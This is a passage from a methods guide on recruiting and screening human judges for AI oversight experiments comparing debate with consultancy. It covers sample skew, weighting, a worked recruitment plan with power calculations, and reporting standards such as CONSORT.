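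Approval-rate filters select on experience. Under a 97% minimum, a worker with one rejection needs at least 34 submissions to qualify, so the rule is hardest on newcomers. Veterans are more likely to be excluded when a study requires a perfect record, as Liu and colleagues did. If each submission has a 99.7% chance of approval, a worker with 100 submissions has a 74% chance of a perfect record, and one with 1,000 has a 5% chance. Real rejections are probably concentrated among careless workers, so the filter removes fewer careful veterans than this calculation suggests.

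*Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) recruited 21 people on Prolific who had a computer, fluent English and teaching experience, then added seven men and seven people aged 50 or over to improve the balance. Only 14 of the final 35 participants were men, and the median age was still 34. Without the seven added men, men would have been a quarter of the group.

Fraud screens also remove some groups more than others. Mercer broke down the people flagged by the three methods in the Pew study.

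| Difference in the share flagged | Trap questions | Prescreening | Voter-file matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic compared with White respondents | +22 points | +19 points | +6 points |
| Men compared with women | +9 points | +6 points | About equal |
| Education group flagged most | College graduates, 11 points above people with some college | High school or less, 13 points above college graduates | All groups within 4 points |

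Dishonest respondents often claim to be Hispanic or under 30, perhaps because researchers want those groups or because the respondents answer yes to every question, including whether they are Hispanic. These figures therefore do not show that Hispanic people answer carelessly. But the screens may also remove some honest members of these groups.

A quota for a scarce group gives people another reason to lie about belonging to it. A team should therefore count people towards a quota only after they pass the fraud screen. Otherwise, it may fill the quota with impostors, remove them later and end up with too few genuine members.

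### When skew changes a result

For two groups, the error in average accuracy is

error = (s − t)(A₁ − A₂),

where s is the first group's share of the sample, t is its share of the target population, and A₁ and A₂ are the two groups' accuracies. Suppose graduates are 70% of the sample and 40% of the target, and are right 80% of the time, compared with 65% for everyone else. The error is 0.3 × 15, or 4.5 points. If both groups were equally accurate, the skew would not matter.

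When an experiment compares protocols, as in the earlier example of the property firm, the effect of a skewed sample depends on how much the groups' gains differ. If debate adds 10 points to graduates' accuracy and 6 to everyone else's, the skew that moved accuracy by 4.5 points moves the average gain by only 1.2.

#### Questions with a right answer

Online samples differ most from the public in knowledge. Tang and colleagues measured the difference between two sets of answers by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares choosing each answer. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The results for one question about online privacy and security were as follows.

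| | Correct | Incorrect | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adults (Pew) | 62.6% | 9.3% | 28.2% |
| Prolific, gender-balanced | 86.6% | 2.8% | 10.6% |

The distance is (0.240 + 0.065 + 0.176)/2, or about 0.24. For the matched Prolific sample, the average distance was 0.23 on knowledge questions but only 0.05 on questions about people's perceptions, such as how much they trust companies. Pew asked its questions in 2019 and Tang and colleagues asked theirs in 2022, so some of the gap may reflect what the public learned in between. The topic also favours people who spend a lot of time online, so the gap could be smaller for a topic such as property law.

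Reading ability seems to vary less with education. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?* (Pei and Jurgens, 2023), 459 Prolific participants each answered ten questions by highlighting words in a passage, and each answer was scored from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the answer key. People with a graduate degree scored 6 points higher than those who had only finished high school. People with a college degree scored 2.7 points higher than the high school group, but that difference was not significant.

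Tang and colleagues' matched sample had 23 percentage points too many graduates. If all these extra graduates had the 6-point advantage in reading, the sample's average reading score would be only 1.4 points too high. An education skew may therefore matter little in a debate about a story the judges can't see, and much more where judges can use what they already know.

Some differences by age and ethnicity were larger. People aged 50 to 54 scored about 12 points higher than those aged 18 to 25. Hispanic participants scored 15 points lower than Asian participants, and Black participants scored 9 points lower. Pei and Jurgens connect the racial and ethnic gaps to unequal education and economic opportunity in the United States. Their model accounted for differences between questions but not for each person's general ability. A few unusually good or bad readers could therefore have produced part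 of a group's difference, and the published p-values understate the uncertainty.

Language can affect how readily people accept an AI system's answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), bilingual participants saw AI answers to trivia questions in English and in another language. They relied on about 55% to 79% of the confidently worded answers, depending on whether the language was English, German, French or Japanese. Researchers who run an experiment only in English could badly misjudge how often overseers working in another language will accept a wrong answer.

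Prior beliefs can also matter, so Rahman and colleagues recruited judges by their views on COVID-19. A census-matched sample might not have contained the right mix of those views.

#### Judgments of value

When people rate whether an answer is offensive, polite or acceptable, two groups can disagree without either being wrong. The aim for such ratings is to represent the groups fairly, and a single average may hide disagreement that a developer needs to know about.

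In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United States and United Kingdom to compare pairs of chatbots. A chatbot's rank among the 28 tested differed from its overall rank by an average of 2.8 places across age groups, 1.5 across political groups and 1.3 across ethnic groups. Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 or over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

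Many of the lower-ranked models were nearly tied, so chance alone would move them a few places. The larger shift across ages is still evidence that age mattered more than politics or ethnicity. All three researchers work for Prolific, which sells demographically balanced samples and benefits from findings that such samples are necessary.

Other studies have found small differences or none. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues found that demographic traits explained about 8% of the variance in whether people labelled tweets as sexist, while the tweets explained much more. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), ten people per scenario chose the better of two actions, and their choices were consistent across nationality, age and gender. Most participants lived in the United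 States or United Kingdom, so the result is weak evidence about differences between more distant cultures.

Whether a group difference appears can depend on the method of analysis. Pei and Jurgens asked 262 people to rate 50 Reddit comments each for offensiveness on a scale of 1 to 5. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25, and Black participants gave ratings 0.18 points higher than Asian participants. Ratings did not differ significantly between men and women or between education groups.

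In *Who and What?*, Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed these ratings with a model that gave each person their own level of harshness. None of the demographic traits then had a clear effect by itself. With only a few dozen people in each age band, a handful of harsh raters can create what looks like a generational difference. The new model also shrinks small effects towards zero, so it could have missed real ones.

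Maurer and colleagues found that age mattered for particular comments, since hateful words affected older people's ratings more. In another dataset, they split the annotators into two demographically similar halves and found that only about half of the effects appeared in both. A second sample with the same demographics may therefore respond differently.

Many oversight questions combine facts and values. The answer to "Is this medical advice acceptable?" depends on whether the advice is true and on how much risk a patient should take. If the team asks about each separately, it can score the factual answers against a key and report the value judgments by participant group.

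### Quotas, representative samples and weighting

Quotas limit how many people from each group can enter a study. A platform's "representative sample" is usually a ready-made set of quotas on a few traits, so readers should check which traits it covers. Rilla and colleagues describe their 3,242 American participants as nationally representative for gender, age and ethnicity. Prolific's *Product Updates* lists quotas for age range and country of residence, and a regional distribution matched to the census. If education matters, a team may have to recruit graduates and non-graduates in separate batches.

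Matched samples cost more and take longer to fill than gender-balanced ones. Tang and colleagues paid $2,784 for their matched Prolific sample, which took 49 hours to fill, and $1,600 for their gender-balanced sample, which took 2.5 hours.

Weighting corrects the proportions after data collection. Each person's weight is their group's share of the target divided by its share of the sample. The calculation for the example with too many graduates is as follows.

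| | Share of sample | Share of target | Weight | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 70% | 40% | 0.57 | 80% |
| Everyone else | 30% | 60% | 2.00 | 65% |

Unweighted accuracy is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 65%, or 75.5%. Weighted accuracy is 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 65%, or 71%.

The correction makes the estimate less precise because it relies heavily on a small group. With 200 judges answering one question each, the standard error rises from 3.0 to 3.9 points. A quota of 80 graduates and 120 others would also give an expected accuracy of 71%, but with a standard error of 3.2 points. Quotas are therefore better when the team knows in advance which trait matters, and weighting is useful for imbalances discovered later.

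Researchers often weight on several traits by raking, which adjusts the weights to match the population on one trait at a time and repeats until all the traits match. Raking on age and education separately can still leave older non-graduates underrepresented. Mercer therefore weighted on combinations such as education by age, and trimmed the most extreme weights so that no individual counted too much.

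Weighting fails when a group is nearly absent. In Tang and colleagues' gender-balanced sample, 2% of people were 65 or over, compared with 20% of the public. In a study of 200 judges with the same imbalance, the four older judges would each need a weight of 10, and if one of them changed a verdict, overall accuracy would move by 5 percentage points. With no older judges, the team would have no one to weight and could draw conclusions only about people under 65.

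Weighting also fails when the people in a group who join a study differ from those who don't. Suppose the non-graduates in the example are right 65% of the time, but non-graduates in the target population would be right only 55% of the time. The target population's true accuracy is then 65%, so the weighted estimate of 71% is still 6 points too high, and a quota would produce the same error.

Tang and colleagues' results on knowledge questions suggest that such differences exist. They raked the matched Prolific sample, removed people who had failed a written attention check, and limited the comparison to people who were under 50 or had some college education. The average distance from the public's answers fell only from 0.23 to 0.17. An older Pew Research Center study of ten online samples also found that how closely a sample matched the population's demographics did not predict its accuracy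 well.

Teams should measure traits more closely related to the task than degrees are. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) describes an exit survey in which participants rated how much they had studied physics, logic, probability, ethics and public policy, from none to advanced. In an experiment on property deeds, a similar question about law would probably be more useful than a question about degrees.

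A team could measure how much law the target population knows, which a census doesn't record, by giving the same unaided questions to a small sample of actual overseers, such as 50 reviewers at property firms. If each reviewer answers 20 questions and their accuracies have a standard deviation of 12 points, the standard error of their average is 1.7 points. That is precise enough to detect a 10-point difference from the crowd, even if both groups have the same mix of ages and degrees.

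## A recruitment plan worked through with numbers

Suppose a team wants to know whether debate helps people judge an AI system's answers about home wiring better than consultancy does. All rates in this hypothetical example are assumptions. Each judge gives five verdicts in each of four sessions. A judge sees only debates or only consultancies across all 20 verdicts, because practice with debates could change how someone reads a consultancy.

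The target population is adults in the United Kingdom with no electrical training who might ask an AI system about wiring and have to decide whether to follow its answer. The team needs hundreds of judges who don't know the subject and will come back for four sessions, so it chooses Prolific.

Three qualified electricians, who take no other part in the study, supply the answers. They work separately through 142 two-option questions, and the team keeps the ones on which all three agree. If each electrician is right 89% of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 100 questions, and about 0.2% of the agreed answers will be wrong. The questions kept are probably clearer than the average wiring question, and the team should say so when it reports the results.

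The team borrows several features from Khan and colleagues:

- The debaters and consultants can quote from wiring rules that the judges can't see, and software marks the genuine quotations. Khan and colleagues caution that their results apply only where debaters can show verified evidence. In their earlier tests on exam questions with no hidden text, arguments from GPT-4 did not make a weaker model judge more accurate.
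- All transcripts have the same 900-word limit, so neither group has more to read.
- Judges read finished transcripts. In the consultancies, a language model has already asked the questions.
- Chance decides separately for each consultancy which answer the consultant defends. With an exact half-and-half split, a judge who had agreed with several consultants in a row would have reason to distrust the next one.

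### How many judges the comparison needs

The team plans for a lead of 5 points (80% against 75%), half of what Khan and colleagues found, because wiring questions may suit debate less well than stories do. To have an 80% chance of detecting that lead at the usual 5% level, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.25)/0.05² ≈ 1,090

independent verdicts. With 20 verdicts per judge and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the team must multiply this by 1.95, which gives 2,125 verdicts, or 107 judges per group. If the correlation were 0.10, it would need 159 per group. Planning for a 10-point lead (88% against 78%) would have required only 22.

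The calculation applies only to these 100 questions. Debate may help more on some questions than on others. If its lead varies between questions with a standard deviation of 10 points, generalizing to all wiring questions introduces an extra standard error of 10/√100, or 1 point, and the chance of detecting the lead falls from 80% to about 68%.

### The order of the screening steps

Cheap steps come first, and every step that can reject someone for poor work comes before random assignment.

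1. Prolific's filters limit the study to fluent English speakers aged 18 or over who live in the United Kingdom.
2. A three-minute questionnaire asks about electrical training, earlier debate studies, education and availability. It also asks whether the person would accept either protocol.
3. Eligible people take a 45-minute trial session with a practice debate, a practice consultancy and ten wiring questions to answer unaided. The instructions say to use nothing except the study page.
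4. The trial session ends with a qualification test of ten factual questions about the practice transcripts, with a pass mark of eight. It checks reading and attention but not knowledge of wiring or skill at judging, because nobody selects the target population for those.
5. The team assigns people to groups at random when they open the first main session. Anyone who passes the test but never comes back therefore leaves before the groups exist.
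6. Both groups get the same attention checks, the same logging of pasted text and the same few obscure questions for estimating chatbot use. The main analysis leaves out only duplicate accounts and records that a software fault has damaged. A second analysis also leaves out people who failed the checks.

At £12 an hour, the questionnaire costs 60p per person and the trial session £9. If 690 people answer it and 138 are ineligible, the questionnaire costs £414 and saves about £990 in trial sessions.

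The team can also use scores on the unaided questions from the trial session to check later whether weak judges left one group more often than the other.

### From the sample back to the invitations

The team starts with the 107 complete records it needs in each group and divides by each assumed rate in turn, rounding up. Dividing by 0.97 gives 111 finishers, by 0.95⁴ gives 137 starters, and by 0.98 gives 140 people to assign. The two groups together need 280 people, which requires 330 who pass, 516 who are eligible and 1,290 invitations.

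| Stage | Assumed share of the previous stage | Without reserves | With 20 reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invited | | 1,290 | 1,380 |
| Eligible | 40% (assumption) | 516 | 552 |
| Passed the trial session | 64% (assumption) | 330 | 353 |
| Assigned | 85% (assumption) | 280 | 300 |
| Started | 98% (assumption) | 274 | 294 |
| Finished all four sessions | 81.5% (assumption) | 222 | 239 |
| Analysed with a complete record | 97% (assumption) | 214 | 232 |

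Three of the rates combine smaller assumptions. Half of those invited answer the questionnaire, and 80% of those who answer are eligible. Of the eligible people, 80% take the trial session, and 80% of those pass. At each main session, 95% of the remaining judges stay in the study.

With 280 people assigned, there is nearly a 60% chance that at least one group ends with fewer than 107 complete records. Assigning 20 reserves along with everyone else lowers that risk to about 6%. Missing the target by two or three judges would do little harm, so the reserves mainly protect against rates slightly worse than the team assumed. The main analysis also keeps the verdicts of people who leave early, which adds some margin.

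Pay for the whole study would total about £13,700. The 1,380 invitations would reach less than 3% of the active British workers that Sehgal and colleagues counted on Prolific.

### When an assumption turns out wrong

Suppose only half of the people who take the trial session pass, instead of 80%. The share of eligible people who pass then falls from 64% to 40%. To assign 300 people, the team needs 883 eligible people and 2,208 invitations, and the extra questionnaires and trial sessions cost about £2,600. A test that rejects half the applicants also leaves a less typical sample, so the team should check whether the test is harder than intended.

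If the team sent only the planned 1,380 invitations, it would end with about 145 complete records. Two other mistakes would leave it with almost the same number.

| What goes wrong | Complete records | What the team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 232 | |
| 40% of eligible people pass, not 64% | 145 | Invite more people |
| Each session keeps 85% of judges, not 95% | 149 | Follow up everyone who left |
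| 62% of finishers have usable records, not 97% | 149 | Report results with and without exclusions |

If only complete records are counted, each of these mistakes lowers the chance of detecting a 5-point lead to about 64%. The low pass rate is the easiest to repair, because people drop out before assignment, so new recruits can replace them fairly. With poor retention, judges would give only about 66% of the planned verdicts, rather than the 86% expected under the original assumptions, and the groups may no longer be comparable.

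Of the 16 contractors who answered a feedback survey for Khan and colleagues, 75% found debates easier to judge than consultancies, so the team may lose more participants from the consultancy group than from the debate group.

A single pilot is an unreliable basis for estimating the share of usable records, which can vary a lot even within one project. *Unpacking Interpretability* (2026) describes two Prolific studies with the same main exclusion rules. The exploratory study kept 73 of 117 submissions (62%), and the confirmatory study kept 73 of 90 (81%). Fourteen people failed both attention checks in the exploratory study, and one did in the confirmatory study.

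### What a published study should report

A reader of a finished study has to work out how its researchers narrowed the participant pool to the people they analysed. Two reporting standards help, although neither was written for oversight experiments.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* calls for reports to describe the participants, give human scores with a measure of uncertainty, and state any differences between the test that people took and the one the model took, such as people answering only a subset of the questions. It refers readers to Wei and colleagues (2025) for fuller guidance on human baselines.

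Its provisional advice for studies of how much AI helps people adds two items that matter for oversight: participants' earlier experience with AI and any training they received in using it. If only one group gets training, the training may also teach that group something about the subject.

AI developers have followed such standards unevenly. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. The developers included many details inconsistently, and a few appeared in none of the reports.

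Clinical trials have a standard way to account for people who never reach the analysis, the flow diagram from CONSORT (2025), a reporting guideline for randomised trials. The diagram starts with the number of people assessed for eligibility. It then gives the number excluded before random assignment, divided into those who did not meet the criteria, those who declined and those excluded for other reasons. For each trial group, it then gives the number of people who were assigned, received the treatment, were lost and entered the analysis, with reasons for the losses.

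The top of the diagram for the wiring study would look like this if every assumption held:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Assessed for eligibility | 690 |
| Did not meet the criteria (138 ineligible, 89 failed the test) | 227 |
| Declined (110 skipped the trial session, 53 did not return after passing) | 163 |
| Randomly assigned | 300 |

The diagram comes with a 30-item checklist. In *CONSORT 2025 statement*, Hopewell, Chan and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to report every assumption behind the sample size, important changes made after the trial began, who is in each analysis, and how they handled missing data. The wiring team would have to report its intraclass correlation of 0.05 and the 5-point lead it planned for. Hopewell and colleagues stress that the checklist does not measure quality, and a team can report a badly designed study in full.

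Neither standard specifically covers secret chatbot use. A reader should look for the rule participants were given, how violations were checked for, and how many people in each group failed those checks.

A study should report how many people it excluded as well as its rules for excluding them. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) describes a Prolific study whose researchers planned to exclude anyone who finished in under four minutes, but nobody did. Only four people failed a separate planned quality check. The paper gives an analysed sample of 200 before it mentions these four, so it is unclear whether the final sample was 200 or 196. A flow diagram showing the number of participants at each stage would have made this clear.

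### The list applied to one debate study

In their study of biased rhetoric, Liu and colleagues report more about recruitment than many teams do. They also disclose changes to their plan, such as cutting the bonus for a correct verdict from $1 to $0.50.

| What to look for | What they report | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pool and filters | Prolific, fluent English, perfect approval record, 35 countries | Education in the demographic table |
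| Test before assignment | One comprehension question, two attempts | How many people failed |
| Assignment | A fixed schedule, filled as people passed the test | Whether the order was random |
| Exclusions | 31 people, with the reasons | The reasons in each group |
| Dropout | 46 returned submissions and 2 that timed out | Which groups they were in and when they left |
| AI use | Nothing | The rule, the checks and the results |

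The 46 returned submissions may come from people who failed the comprehension question, which would be harmless, or from people who left during the main debate, which could bias the comparison.

The gap on AI use matters because the researchers kept a debate with biased rhetoric only if the rhetoric moved at least one of six language models towards the side using it and moved none away. A participant who secretly asked a chatbot might therefore have been especially likely to follow the rhetoric.

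In the published verdicts, people chose the first speaker's side 67% of the time when that side used the rhetoric and 50% of the time when the other side did. Half of that difference is the 8.6-point effect in the paper. For the six models, the shares were 65% and 15%, which gives an effect of about 25 points. If such models had supplied 10% of the verdicts recorded as human, the effect among the people who judged for themselves would have been about 6.7 points rather than 8.6.
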